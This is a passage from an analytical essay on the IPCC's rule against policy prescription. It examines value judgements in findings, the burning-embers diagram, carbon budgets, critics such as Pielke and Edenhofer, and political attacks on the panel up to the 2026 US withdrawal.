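Many IPCC authors would not share the philosophers' near consensus. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen (2020) interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they held to the value-free ideal, both when advising policymakers and when taking part in public debate. But Gundersen thinks the ideal conflicts with their views on scientists' moral responsibility and on the aim of producing something useful for policy. For example, an author who chooses to report a finding because policymakers need it has already made a judgement about what matters to them.

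The interviews are evidence of what these authors aim at, not of whether they achieve it. Falling short would not refute them, because, as Brown points out, an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody fully attains it, just as a judge may aim at perfect impartiality. He objects that scientists should not pursue this ideal, because doing so means ignoring the consequences of their mistakes.

Other climate scientists reject the value-free ideal outright. RealClimate (2024), a climate science blog, criticised an article that said scientists should have no prior interest in the outcome of their studies. RealClimate asks whether a doctor working on a vaccine should not want it to work, and calls the notion that scientists don't care about their results "bizarre". This answers the article well, but it is a weaker reply to the value-free ideal, which allows the doctor to hope for success. The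 ideal only forbids treating that hope as a reason to believe the vaccine works, which few doctors would dispute.

### Why findings and recommendations can still differ

A finding can depend on values without being a recommendation, as criminal trials show. A jury may convict only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt, and this high standard rests on the value judgement that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. The verdict still settles only whether the defendant committed the crime. To decide the sentence, the judge has to consider many things that the jury did not.

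Likewise, assessors who use the 20% threshold to call the chemical dangerous have let values influence a finding, but they have not said whether governments should ban, tax, label or tolerate it. To answer that, a government would need to know what the alternatives cost and who would pay, and to decide how much it cared. Two governments could accept the finding and choose different policies without either being inconsistent.

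The argument from inductive risk therefore defeats a claim to neutrality in the second sense, but not the rule against prescription. Assessment authors can follow that rule and still admit that they made value judgements. Brown and Havstad want scientists to disclose such judgements in their publications. They compare this to declaring conflicts of interest, which is now routine, although some people once thought it would undermine scientists' authority.

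The distinction between findings and recommendations weakens when a law ties an action to a finding. If a statute requires the government to ban anything that causes cancer, scientists who declare a chemical carcinogenic have more or less banned it, and they know this when they choose their threshold. The climate convention similarly ties action to the word "dangerous". Assessments can also steer policy by leaving options out. Mercure, Barker and Salas argue in *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking* that Working Group III's modelled scenarios were implicitly prescriptive, though the group's rule forbids prescribing policy. This objection concerns which options the group studied, so it would still apply if the group had reported every probability perfectly.

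### The burning embers

The IPCC's 2001 report on impacts contained a diagram soon known as the "burning embers". Each of its five columns represents a "reason for concern", such as harm to unique ecosystems or the chance of large and abrupt changes. Each column rises with global temperature and shades from white through yellow to red as the risks increase. The colours blur into one another because the authors had to rely on expert judgement to combine uncertain regional findings into a global picture.

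The authors hoped to estimate only how the risks grew with temperature, and to leave governments to decide, using the diagram, what counted as "dangerous anthropogenic interference" under the climate convention. Some government reviewers did not accept this division. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying that the science was sufficient to inform a judgement about danger came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought that the diagram showed dangerous impacts starting at far too high a temperature.

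The disagreement returned with the next report, in 2007. An American reviewer found the corresponding chapter too normative and prescriptive, and even close to "theological". A German reviewer found the same draft not relevant enough and wanted it to engage much more closely with the political discussion of 2 °C as the limit beyond which warming becomes dangerous, so the authors had no way to satisfy both.

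Sociologists call this kind of dispute *boundary work*, the effort to settle what counts as science and what counts as politics. Thomas Gieryn, who developed the idea, mostly studied scientists who draw the line to protect their own authority. In the IPCC, government officials draw it too. Sheila Jasanoff's work on how countries judge public knowledge suggests one reason they draw it in different places: Americans and Germans have different ideas of where science ends. A simpler explanation is national interest. The European Union had adopted 2 °C as its goal and the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, so each reviewer's idea of good science suited his or her government.

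In *One world or two?*, Sundqvist, Gasper and colleagues distinguish two views of such cases. The "two-worlds" view treats science and policy as clearly separate, while the "one-world" view treats them as tightly coupled. The history of the embers supports the one-world view as a description of how the IPCC works, since nobody found a natural line that the reviewers had to accept. The line they settled on can still matter, just as a border between countries matters even though it was negotiated.

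The diagram also shows how the wish to look neutral can lead people to remove the wrong thing. A draft for the report completed in 2014 had dotted lines relating the columns to the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets. At the approval session, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the lines "to appear scientifically neutral", according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on UN negotiations.

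Governments had by then adopted 2 °C as a goal under the climate convention, so a line at 2 °C recorded their agreement without endorsing it. A delegate who thought the goal too strict or too lax could have used the line to argue for a change. The value judgements were in the colours, because the authors had decided how much harm to show as yellow and how much as red. Without the lines, the diagram would have been less useful for policy but would have depended just as much on those judgements. With or without the lines, it follows the rule against prescription because it doesn't recommend a temperature target.

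### The 2014 summary on limiting climate change

John Broome, a moral philosopher and an author for Working Group III, saw governments approve its summary in 2014. He wrote in a blog post for the *London Review of Books* that the search for consensus made the text vaguer in many places, and that in some of them "not much substance remained". Brown and Havstad quote the post as an example of political control over a document that the public takes to be scientific.

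Broome's experience was not typical of the IPCC. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes research in *Science Advances* that compared early and final drafts of eight IPCC summaries from 2007 and 2014. Most of the summaries were longer and clearer after government review, and had more examples, which counts against the idea that delegates generally dilute the text. But in a handful of cases, large chunks of highly political material disappeared from particular sections, and a promise of neutrality matters most for that kind of material.

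Delegates may want a passage removed even if it recommends nothing. In Agrawala's example, the competing statements about past and future emissions were both descriptive, but each helped one side in the treaty talks. Under a rule of strict neutrality, a delegation could object to either statement for favouring somebody's policy. Yet deleting it would not make the summary neutral, because the omission would favour the countries that the fact embarrassed. Under a rule that forbids only prescription, the delegation could not object on that ground, and both statements could stay.

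## The views that assessments should map options or recommend openly

People who find the IPCC's claim to neutrality unconvincing have proposed two alternatives. Assessments could map the options, describing a range of policies with their costs and drawbacks, and leave the choice to governments. Or they could recommend policies openly. Only the second would require giving up the rule against prescription.

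### Pielke's four roles

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Suppose that a town floods every few years. A *pure scientist* studies the river out of curiosity and leaves others to find a use for the results. A *science arbiter* answers the council's factual questions, such as how often to expect water above a certain height. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the council's choice by urging it to build a flood wall. An *honest broker* tries to clarify or widen the choice by comparing the wall with moving the houses, restoring the marshes upstream or paying for repairs, and by explaining what each would cost and who would pay.

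Pielke objects to advocacy only when the people doing it claim to be doing something else. In late 2024, when more than 230 people met in Kuala Lumpur to plan the IPCC's next assessment, he accused the organisation of moving towards "overt climate advocacy" despite its promise to be neutral. He compared this to a government statistical agency promoting the president's policies with every unemployment report.

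Pielke's main example was a speech by Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, at the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku. Skea spoke of urgency and the benefits of acting soon, and said that renewables, particularly wind and solar, had by far the largest potential within energy. He also said that joining the Global Methane Pledge, an agreement to cut methane emissions, could bring rapid results. Pielke thinks a neutral IPCC would also have discussed nuclear power, geothermal energy, natural gas and carbon capture, and would not have promoted a pledge.

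Some of this is weaker evidence than Pielke suggests. A government that cares little about near-term warming can accept the remark about methane and still stay out of the pledge, so the remark is close to conditional. The remark about renewables is a factual claim. If experts disagree about it, as Pielke says they do, Skea put it too flatly, but a one-sided finding is not a recommendation. The neutrality standard in the 1998 Principles also applies to reports, and this was a speech. "Urgency" is harder to defend, because it implies that someone should act soon.

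The public may not distinguish between a report and a speech by the person in charge of it, and some IPCC authors are uneasy about this. *Science for transformative change* (Lidskog, 2024) quotes one who said that authors hear "over and over again" that they must not prescribe, and then the heads of the IPCC say things that sound "a little bit or a lot like advocacy".

Pielke is less severe about the reports themselves. He thinks that in the latest assessment, Working Group I largely kept to its mandate in the fields he knows, Working Group II often slipped into advocacy, and a fairly narrow group of experts seemed to have captured Working Group III. He wants the IPCC to act as a science arbiter on empirical questions and as an honest broker on policy. Authors can currently obey the rule against prescription while leaving out most of the options. His approach would keep the rule but demand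 more of them.

### Charting pathways

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) sets out in more detail how an assessment could map options. Ottmar Edenhofer is a German economist and former co-chair of Working Group III, and Martin Kowarsch is a philosopher.

*Cartography of policy paths* (2015), an earlier version of the article, starts from three models of scientific advice described by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the *technocratic* model, researchers choose both the goals of policy and the means, and politicians turn these into law. In the *decisionist* model, politicians choose the goals and researchers find the means, supposedly without making value judgements. In the *pragmatic* model, researchers, politicians and the public discuss both. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the IPCC's 2007 report mostly followed the decisionist model, because it explored ways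 of limiting climate change but recommended no target.

They object that researchers cannot choose or even describe means without making value judgements. They also think politicians should not fix a goal before knowing what reaching it would involve. If researchers treat the 2 °C goal as given and look only for ways to achieve it, nobody uses their findings to ask whether the goal was sensible.

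This second objection draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw inquiry as a way of solving practical problems. As Edenhofer and Kowarsch summarise him, inquiry has five steps:

1. People notice a problem.
2. They analyse it and decide what would count as solving it.
3. They think of possible means.
4. They examine the consequences of those means, and may change the goal as a result.
5. After acting, they check whether things turned out as they expected.

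Their example is bioenergy, or energy from crops, wood and other plant matter. Governments want to keep warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible, so they tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy. At first this seems to work, partly because the world uses a lot of bioenergy. The air also gets cleaner as people burn less fossil fuel. But farmers clear land to grow the crops, which releases carbon dioxide, and food may become more expensive. Once governments add food security to their original goals, they may look for other ways to limit warming, or decide that staying below 2 °C is not worth the harm.

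An assessment written on this model would present several *pathways*, each combining a goal, the means of reaching it and the likely consequences. The authors would state their value judgements. They would have to agree on how good the evidence about each pathway was, but not on which pathway was best. The public and politicians would debate that after publication, and the next assessment would examine the effects of the chosen policies. Edenhofer and Kowarsch add that this would make it harder for politicians to hide behind scientists by claiming that the science left only one option.

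They also define prescription more broadly than the IPCC's slogan does, as taking a side, openly or by implication, on a disputed question of values on which the public has no consensus. A report could therefore be prescriptive without recommending anything, for example if its authors based every pathway on the assumption that economies should keep growing. But if the public did agree on a goal, authors could apparently endorse it without prescribing. The definition depends heavily on how much agreement counts as a consensus.

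### The carbon budget as conditional advice

A single number can also serve as conditional advice. The *remaining carbon budget* is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without pushing warming past a chosen limit. Bremer and Wagner (2025) write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC moved to this way of thinking between its fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014. Before then, discussion centred on limiting each year's emissions to hold the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air steady. The budget shifted attention to total emissions over time.

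The idea works because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Let *W* be the warming still allowed, after subtracting what other gases will cause, and let *k* be the warming from each thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Then, in thousands of billions of tonnes,

remaining budget = *W* / *k*.

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Let *W* be 0.3 °C. Scientists do not know *k* exactly, but suppose they think it is equally likely to be above or below 0.5 °C, and has a two-in-three chance of being below 0.6 °C. A budget of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 trillion tonnes, or 600 billion, then gives the world an even chance of staying within the limit. A two-in-three chance requires a smaller budget of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 trillion tonnes, or 500 billion. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the larger budget lasts fifteen years and the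 smaller one twelve and a half.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set a goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C, and ideally to 1.5 °C, so scientists who calculate a carbon budget for those limits are not choosing the limits themselves. But the agreement does not specify how likely success should be. Someone has to choose between an even chance and a two-in-three chance, and the evidence alone cannot settle that choice, just as it cannot settle the thresholds in the argument from inductive risk.

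Authors can map options on a small scale by printing a table of carbon budgets for several temperature limits and several chances of staying within each. Staying neutral is harder when a politician or journalist wants one figure, because whoever picks the figure also picks the odds. The table also leaves open how to divide the budget among countries, which depends on what people think is fair.

Scientists also influenced the goal itself. Livingston, Thoni and Beck (2024), in *Making warming worlds*, studied the Structured Expert Dialogue, a forum in which scientists and negotiators discussed the long-term temperature goal. They found that scientific and technical thinking about the future had shaped how governments defined the goal, favouring numerical targets over questions of geopolitics and of who would gain or lose. Governments adopted the goal and could drop it, but IPCC authors who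 say they only work out what it requires are not working from a purely political choice.

Readers may also drop the condition from a statement such as "to meet this goal, the world would need to" and keep only the requirement to act. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2023), a journalists' guide to the IPCC's most recent assessment, introduced the assessment as detailing "what must be done to solve" climate change.

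### How a map can become a corridor

For its 2014 report, Working Group III drew on *integrated assessment models*, which are computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Modellers use them mainly to look for the cheapest way of meeting a target. Many of the scenarios that met the 2 °C target relied on *bioenergy with carbon capture and storage*, a technology that was largely unproven. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and power stations would burn them, capture the gas and store it underground, leaving less carbon dioxide in the air than before.

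Oliver Geden, Kevin Anderson and other critics saw these scenarios as a way to keep policymakers interested by telling them what they wanted to hear, that they could still meet their targets despite failing to cut emissions. Another worry was that the scenarios might help bring about the future they described. The IPCC's authors never recommended building such power stations. But after 2015 the technology appeared more and more often in national policy scenarios, including those of the British company National Grid, and people came to treat it as indispensable.

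Beck and Mahony, who study the IPCC, used this controversy in *The politics of anticipation* (2018) to examine the politics of producing pathways for policymakers. In another article that year, *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*, they wrote that the IPCC can bring some policy options into discussion while obscuring others. *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation* (Beck and Oomen, 2021) argues more specifically that the IPCC, as map-maker, has also been a "corridor maker", because its authors agreed on a limited set of pathways that the models showed to be technically feasible and cost-efficient. In its account, this narrowed the range of futures that people discussed and left out many of the cultural and political conditions for removing carbon dioxide on such a scale.

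It is hard to tell how much the scenarios influenced planners. Once governments had adopted the Paris goal, with little of the carbon budget left, planners had good reason to consider carbon removal regardless of what the IPCC had published. The critics' case would be stronger with evidence that planners took up the technology because of the scenarios and would otherwise have preferred something else. But the complaint that the IPCC mapped too few options does not depend on such evidence.

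The episode seems to have resulted from a failure to follow Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, although Edenhofer co-chaired the group responsible. They use bioenergy as an example of a means whose side effects might lead people to reconsider the 2 °C goal. A report that followed their model would have presented the scenarios with large-scale carbon removal alongside others in which governments cut emissions much faster, or in which warming passed 2 °C, and described the drawbacks of each, so that governments could see more clearly what they were relying on.

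The natural reply to Beck and Oomen is to widen the range of scenarios. Some modellers have started to explore futures in which economic growth is no longer the default aim. *Policy mixes for sustainable development pathways* (Dombrowsky, Iacobuţă and colleagues, 2024) looks at how integrated assessment models represent combinations of policies. This matters because a model cannot show the effects of a policy it cannot represent. The geographer Noel Castree and colleagues want assessments to be openly political, with room for many worldviews, including those that question endless growth.

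Somebody still has to choose which options an assessment maps, however wide the range. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They would therefore involve policymakers and other affected people in choosing the pathways, and make sure that the pathways reflect competing values. This could help, but a government that dislikes an option is unlikely to ask for it to be included. Many governments would also regard a scenario without economic growth as a political statement, even though leaving it out is political too. A wider map would be fairer, but it might still not be neutral in the strict sense of 1998.

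### Authors who want to say more

In December 2023, several IPCC authors complained in the British newspaper *The Guardian* about the limits on what they could write. According to an account of the story in the American magazine *Salon*, *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023), five lead authors argued that scientists should be able to prescribe policies and oversee how governments carry them out.

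Sonia Seneviratne, an IPCC vice-chair and the most senior author Salon quotes, asked for less than that. She said that scientists need at some point to tell policymakers that "if you want to achieve this aim", certain policies are necessary. The rule against prescription already permits such conditional advice. But she also said it was becoming harder "to be policy relevant without being prescriptive".

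The shrinking carbon budget may explain why. When the budget was large, many combinations of policies could have met the goal, so stating what the goal required left governments plenty of choice. As the budget shrinks, fewer combinations remain. If only one were left, stating what the goal required would amount to naming those policies, and a government could reject them only by giving up the goal.

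Gert-Jan Nabuurs, a coordinating lead author of three IPCC reports, was closer to asking for the power to prescribe. He called it a problem that authors "can't make hard statements on what should be done". He also thought that countries had growing influence over the IPCC. Permission to recommend would not reduce that influence and might increase it, because governments would have more reason to interfere with the text.

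Glavovic, Smith and White (2022), in *The tragedy of climate change science*, proposed that climate scientists halt their research. They describe an unwritten contract in which society pays for science and science helps to improve life. In their view the contract is broken, because governments agree that the science is settled but have not acted on it. They contrast this with Covid-19, when governments took radical action based on science that was still emerging. Their article for a general audience, *Scientists call for a moratorium on climate change research* (University of Waikato, 2022), adds that carbon dioxide emissions were 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment.

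They consider three options. The first is for scientists to keep collecting evidence and stay neutral, which they think has failed. The second is for scientists to do more social science and more advocacy, including civil disobedience. They find this more promising, but see little evidence that it has worked so far. They choose the third option, which they call "unpalatable". It would halt all IPCC assessments, and research that does little more than document warming and failed attempts to adapt to it, until governments act in good faith.

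They doubt that advocacy would bring about change quickly enough, so their argument doesn't support having the IPCC recommend policies. The moratorium would put little pressure on governments that ignore IPCC reports, and those looking for an excuse to wait could say that they had no up-to-date assessment. According to Bremer and Wagner, other scholars replied that the contract was being renegotiated, not broken, and that the IPCC should make better use of the social sciences and humanities.

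Two interview studies give some idea of what other IPCC authors think. For Lidskog's study, Adam Standring interviewed 18 experts in 2020. None of them questioned the rule, and all thought that the IPCC had largely kept to it. They described three ways of doing so:

- They discuss options and consequences, and avoid saying who is responsible for emissions.
- They start from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the Paris Agreement.
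- They present climate change in terms that fit the way policymakers already understand it.

Advice that starts from adopted goals is also conditional. The other two methods seem more tactful than neutral, because a report that never mentions responsibility favors the countries and companies that are most responsible. A few of the experts expected the rule to become harder to follow as the policies needed to meet the Paris goals became more radical.

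Bremer and Wagner found more frustration when they interviewed nine IPCC authors between October 2024 and January 2025. The interviewees tended to agree that the rule made the IPCC's work more legitimate. But they sometimes felt that the findings clearly showed what governments had to do, and that the rule prevented them from saying so. After long experience of strong evidence failing to lead to action, some scientists felt the urge to spell out what should happen. In the IPCC's early years, scientists could believe that such evidence would lead to action almost by itself.

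The samples are too small and too different to show that IPCC authors lost patience between the two studies. The sixth assessment alone had nearly 800 authors and review editors. About two-thirds of the people Lidskog's team approached did not take part, and only three of the 18 who did came from the Global South. Five of Bremer and Wagner's nine participants had worked on the physical science, and six were based in Europe.

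### Would governments listen to recommendations?

The case for recommending openly depends on the premise that governments ignore neutral findings and would take more notice of advice. Emissions have continued to rise, but governments have many reasons for not cutting them that are unrelated to how the IPCC words its reports. Cuts can be expensive, fossil-fuel companies lobby against them, and each country would prefer the others to go first. Emissions might also have risen further without the IPCC. Lidskog thinks the Paris Agreement would probably not exist without the IPCC's work, although he finds that the IPCC has had limited influence on national policies.

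Open recommendations have also failed. Global emissions kept rising after the 1988 Toronto conference called on governments to cut them. One conference is weak evidence, and bodies that already make recommendations to a single government would be a better test. But supporters of open recommendations need at least some cases in which a recommendation led a government to act when findings alone had not.

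The main objection to recommending openly is that governments would no longer approve the reports. An oil exporter, for example, could hardly consent to a recommendation to stop producing oil. Bremer and Wagner write that the consensus among governments on the state of knowledge is arguably a greater achievement than the contents of each report. One of Lidskog's interviewees placed this consensus somewhere between "remarkable" and "miraculous". Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect that policymakers who disagree with a position taken in an assessment are likely to reject the whole assessment, including its findings.

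The reply may be too pessimistic about whether governments would approve any recommendations. They agree on recommendations in treaties and declarations, and the IPCC's own 1990 report contained some. Delegates would more likely bargain over each recommendation until nobody objected, as they already do at the annual climate conferences, where they have argued over whether to call for "phasing out" fossil fuels or a "transition away" from them. Authors who had hoped to make strong statements would then end up with weaker ones, and the IPCC would be repeating the negotiations that governments took away from it in 1990.

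This objection applies differently to the two AI assessments. They need no government approval, but governments could still reject their advice or stop cooperating. IPCC authors could also avoid the approval session by publishing recommendations separately, under their own names. Governments would not have to endorse the advice, but anyone who disliked it would know that the same people had written the findings.

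## Did the rule protect climate assessment from partisan attack?

The IPCC gave up negotiating policy after its first report in 1990 and wrote neutrality into its principles in 1998, so there is a long record to judge the rule by. If the rule protected the IPCC, several things should be true:

- Governments that dislike its findings stay members.
- They keep paying for it.
- Its main findings survive the approval sessions.
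- Treaty negotiators and courts use them.
- People trust it about equally, whichever party they support.

A well-protected assessment could still face many attacks. *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), another part of the Cambridge book on the IPCC, reports that Agrawala took the fossil-fuel lobby's long search for weaknesses in IPCC reports as indirect evidence of the panel's influence. Companies have little reason to pay lobbyists to discredit a report that governments ignore.

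It is more useful to ask what critics accused the IPCC of, because a promise to recommend nothing can answer only some accusations.

### The attacks and the charges

| Date | Attack | Main charge | Could neutrality answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Critics say the authors improperly rewrote Chapter 8 of the 1995 report | Misconduct | No |
| 2002 | The United States backs a rival to Robert Watson, who loses the chair | Advocacy, according to an oil company; Washington gave a different reason | Partly |
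| 2009 | Hackers publish climate scientists' emails | Misconduct | No |
| 2010 | Critics publicise mistakes in the 2007 report | Error and alarmism | No |
| 2010 | A review warns IPCC leaders about their public statements | Advocacy | For the reports, but not for the leaders |
| 2011 | The US House of Representatives votes to end funding | Misconduct and cost | Partly |
| 2018 | Four governments refuse to "welcome" the report on 1.5 °C | No shared charge; the United States would not endorse the findings | No |
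| 2025–26 | The United States misses a session, then announces that it is leaving | Cost, sovereignty and "radical climate policies" | Partly |
| 2026 | President Trump attacks a high-emissions scenario | Alarmism | No |

Only two of the nine were mainly about advocacy, and both concerned public statements by IPCC leaders rather than recommendations in the reports. Defenders of the rule could see this as a success, since the reports gave critics no recommendations to quote, but critics easily found other charges to make.

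### Chapter 8 and the chairmanship

In 1995 the IPCC reported for the first time that research pointed to a "discernible human influence" on the climate, as Harvey and Schonhardt (2026) recall in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. Chapter 8 of the Working Group I report set out the evidence. The chapter's lead author, the American climate scientist Benjamin Santer, revised it after governments met in Madrid to approve the summary.

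In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked the revision in *The Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that someone had removed passages expressing doubt after the chapter was accepted, and he called this the most disturbing corruption of peer review he had seen in sixty years. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group, had already circulated a similar charge. Santer and about forty colleagues replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the IPCC's procedures required.

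Avoiding recommendations could not help Santer, because the disputed finding was purely descriptive and came from the working group with the least to do with policy. He needed to show that he had followed the procedures, and the IPCC needed procedures that outsiders could check. The IPCC later added review editors, who make sure that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments.

Advocacy may have played a larger part in 2002, when Robert Watson lost his bid for a second term as chair. The United States, India and many developing countries backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian economist and engineer. The US government said it wanted a chair from a developing country. Watson openly criticised fossil-fuel interests, so his supporters suspected that the oil industry had helped to defeat him. In February 2001, an ExxonMobil adviser had sent the White House a memo, asking whether the United States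 could have Watson replaced and complaining that he was using the media to promote his own views.

The US government's stated reason was also plausible, and developing countries had an obvious interest in electing Pachauri. If the allegation is true, Watson lost the chair because of his own remarks, since the reports he oversaw recommended nothing. But the change of chair did not soften the findings. In 2007 the IPCC called climate warming "unequivocal", and the US delegation joined the consensus.

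### Emails, glaciers and the 2010 review

In November 2009 hackers published emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, some of whose scientists had written for the IPCC. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data to exaggerate global warming. Kari De Pryck, a social scientist who studies the IPCC, calls this accusation false in an essay for the *Green European Journal*.

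Some of the critics' other complaints were correct. The 2007 report warned that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. De Pryck traces this date to a document the IPCC cited, in which 2350 was mistyped as 2035. The report also said that 55% of the Netherlands was below sea level, when the true figure was 26%. Both mistakes made the danger look greater than it was, so critics could accuse the IPCC of alarmism as well as carelessness.

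These charges fit Brown and Havstad's argument that people who think of the IPCC as purely scientific will attack it as bad science. But any influential report with a mistake about glaciers would probably have attracted the same criticism, whether or not its authors claimed to be neutral.

Pachauri made matters worse. When an Indian government paper questioned how fast the glaciers were melting, he dismissed it as "voodoo science". He had also spoken in favour of particular actions. In 2008 he suggested that people give up meat one day a week. In August 2009 the news agency AFP asked him about the campaign to cut atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million, well below the level at the time. He said he could not take a position as IPCC chair, because the IPCC makes no recommendations, but that as a human being he fully supported the goal.

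Like Ressa in 2026, he relied on the public to notice which role he was speaking in. The IPCC then had no communications staff of its own to explain which statements were official, and its founding organisations handled even its press releases.

In 2010 the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national academies of science, to review the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers concluded that the IPCC had been successful overall but needed fundamental changes to its management. They noted that critics had accused its leaders of advocating specific climate policies, and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. They wanted guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC and how.

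This warning is the clearest support for the rule in the record. The reviewers had no stake in attacking climate science, and they thought advocacy did harm. But this was an informed opinion, and they had not measured how much trust the IPCC lost because of Pachauri's remarks. Survey experiments, which the next section covers, test this more directly. The reviewers also found many problems unrelated to advocacy, such as how the IPCC chose its authors and described uncertainty.

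In May 2011 the IPCC adopted a communications strategy based on being policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and set up an executive committee to respond to problems between sessions. In *IPCC report card*, a post on the RealClimate blog, Gavin (2010) had expected the proposed reforms to strengthen the IPCC's credibility, but doubted that they would make its conclusions less contentious, given how opponents were already presenting the review.

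### Votes against the findings

In February 2011, before the reforms were complete, the US House voted 244 to 179 to stop funding the IPCC. Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Missouri Republican who proposed the cut, cited the leaked emails and called the panel's science dubious. He also complained that supporters of emissions trading were using its findings to justify what he saw as a new energy tax.

Like Lawson with Kyoto, Luetkemeyer faulted the IPCC for a policy it had never recommended. The Senate later rejected the spending bill that contained the cut.

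At the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would have meant endorsing it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion", which did not commit any country to its contents.

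None of the four had blocked the report's summary two months earlier, when the IPCC approved it by consensus. Neutrality probably made approval easier, because approving the text did not commit a government to any policy. The dispute began when other governments wanted to give the findings political weight. Even so, the European Union and its allies used the report's evidence at Katowice to push for detailed rules under the Paris Agreement.

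### The American exit

In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped a US delegation from attending an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), it was the first session the United States had missed since the panel was founded. NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported Working Group III and abolished the job of one of the group's two co-chairs.

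On 7 January 2026, in *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026), Trump formally ordered American agencies to leave 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the climate convention. He gave no reason specific to the IPCC. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (White House, 2026), accuses many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". It also says that they cost American taxpayers billions, achieve little and often criticise US policies.

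The rule could rebut only the charge about climate policies, which the White House may not have aimed at the IPCC. If it did, someone there either didn't know that the panel makes no recommendations or didn't believe it. A simpler explanation for the attack is that Trump calls climate change a hoax, while the IPCC says that people are causing it. Avoiding policy recommendations would not resolve that disagreement.

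The list of 66 organisations is a rough test of whether neutrality mattered. It includes organisations that promote a cause, such as the International Solar Alliance, but also the IPCC's counterpart on biodiversity and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which mostly compiles statistics about metals. Carbon Brief points out that the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, is not on the list. In 2025 the administration had threatened countries with tariffs and loss of visa rights if they supported the organisation's plan to cut emissions from ships.

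The administration left bodies that recommend nothing but stayed in one that makes rules and had recently angered it. Perhaps it stayed because those rules affect American trade and members can help block them. This is only a guess from one list, but it conflicts with the idea that governments stay in assessments mainly because assessments require nothing of them.

Leaving the IPCC has practical consequences, although the panel has no formal procedure for it. Carbon Brief estimates that the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel, or $67 million. In 2024 it gave about $1.8 million, according to Harvey and Schonhardt, while Germany, the second-largest contributor, gave $383,000. The United States gave nothing in 2025. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017. They may do so again, but in October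 2025 the IPCC warned of an "accelerating decline" in annual contributions.

American scientists still take part in the IPCC. A group of universities now nominates authors in place of the State Department, and it put forward 282 people in 2025. The IPCC chose 63 US scientists, though far fewer federal scientists than usual were willing to be nominated. Philanthropists and the universities are raising money for the scientists' travel.

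By staying away, Washington also gives up its power to hold up the next summaries.

Trump's attacks continued after he withdrew the United States from the IPCC as contrary to American interests. In a May 2026 post, he declared "good riddance" to RCP8.5, a scenario with very high carbon emissions, and claimed that the UN's "top climate committee" had just admitted that the scenario was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that the IPCC had admitted no such thing. Fox News reports that Trump also used the post to accuse Democrats of using "Climate Alarmism" to promote their energy policies.

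### What the IPCC kept

Only the United States has announced that it is leaving the IPCC. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other major oil and gas exporters have stayed for almost four decades. Michael Oppenheimer, a long-time IPCC author, told Harvey and Schonhardt that the panel had been "singularly successful" in winning the trust of all governments.

Governments also approved every summary by consensus through the sixth assessment, which ended in March 2023. They included summaries of the reports on 1.5 °C of warming, land and the oceans, approved during Trump's first term. The US delegation said in 2018 that accepting a report did not mean endorsing its findings, but it did not stop other governments from accepting the report.

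These sessions can be contentious. More than 650 people from 135 countries registered for the last session of the sixth assessment, in Interlaken, Switzerland, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators are hurting their inclusivity* describes some of the disputes, drawing on the Bulletin's reporting. Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. China wanted the text to omit how far emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5 °C, but accepted the same figures in a chart. Saudi Arabia also tried and failed to delete "adverse" from a reference to adverse impacts.

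The session ran two days late. By the end, no delegates from Africa or South America remained, and one delegate had protested in tears that the people struggling most were the ones having to leave. An approved summary can therefore reflect which delegates could afford to change their flights.

It's hard to know how much of this consensus is due to the rule. The approval procedure explains it equally well, because governments that have argued over every line find it awkward to disown the result. De Pryck calls neutrality a "mantra" and thinks the summaries stay politically inoffensive by using generalities that neither upset nor blame anyone. In her view, the IPCC's legitimacy comes from a process that all sides regard as fair, and its refusal to take political positions helps preserve the status quo. If she is right, some of the protection comes from leaving out what governments would object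 to, which goes well beyond avoiding recommendations.

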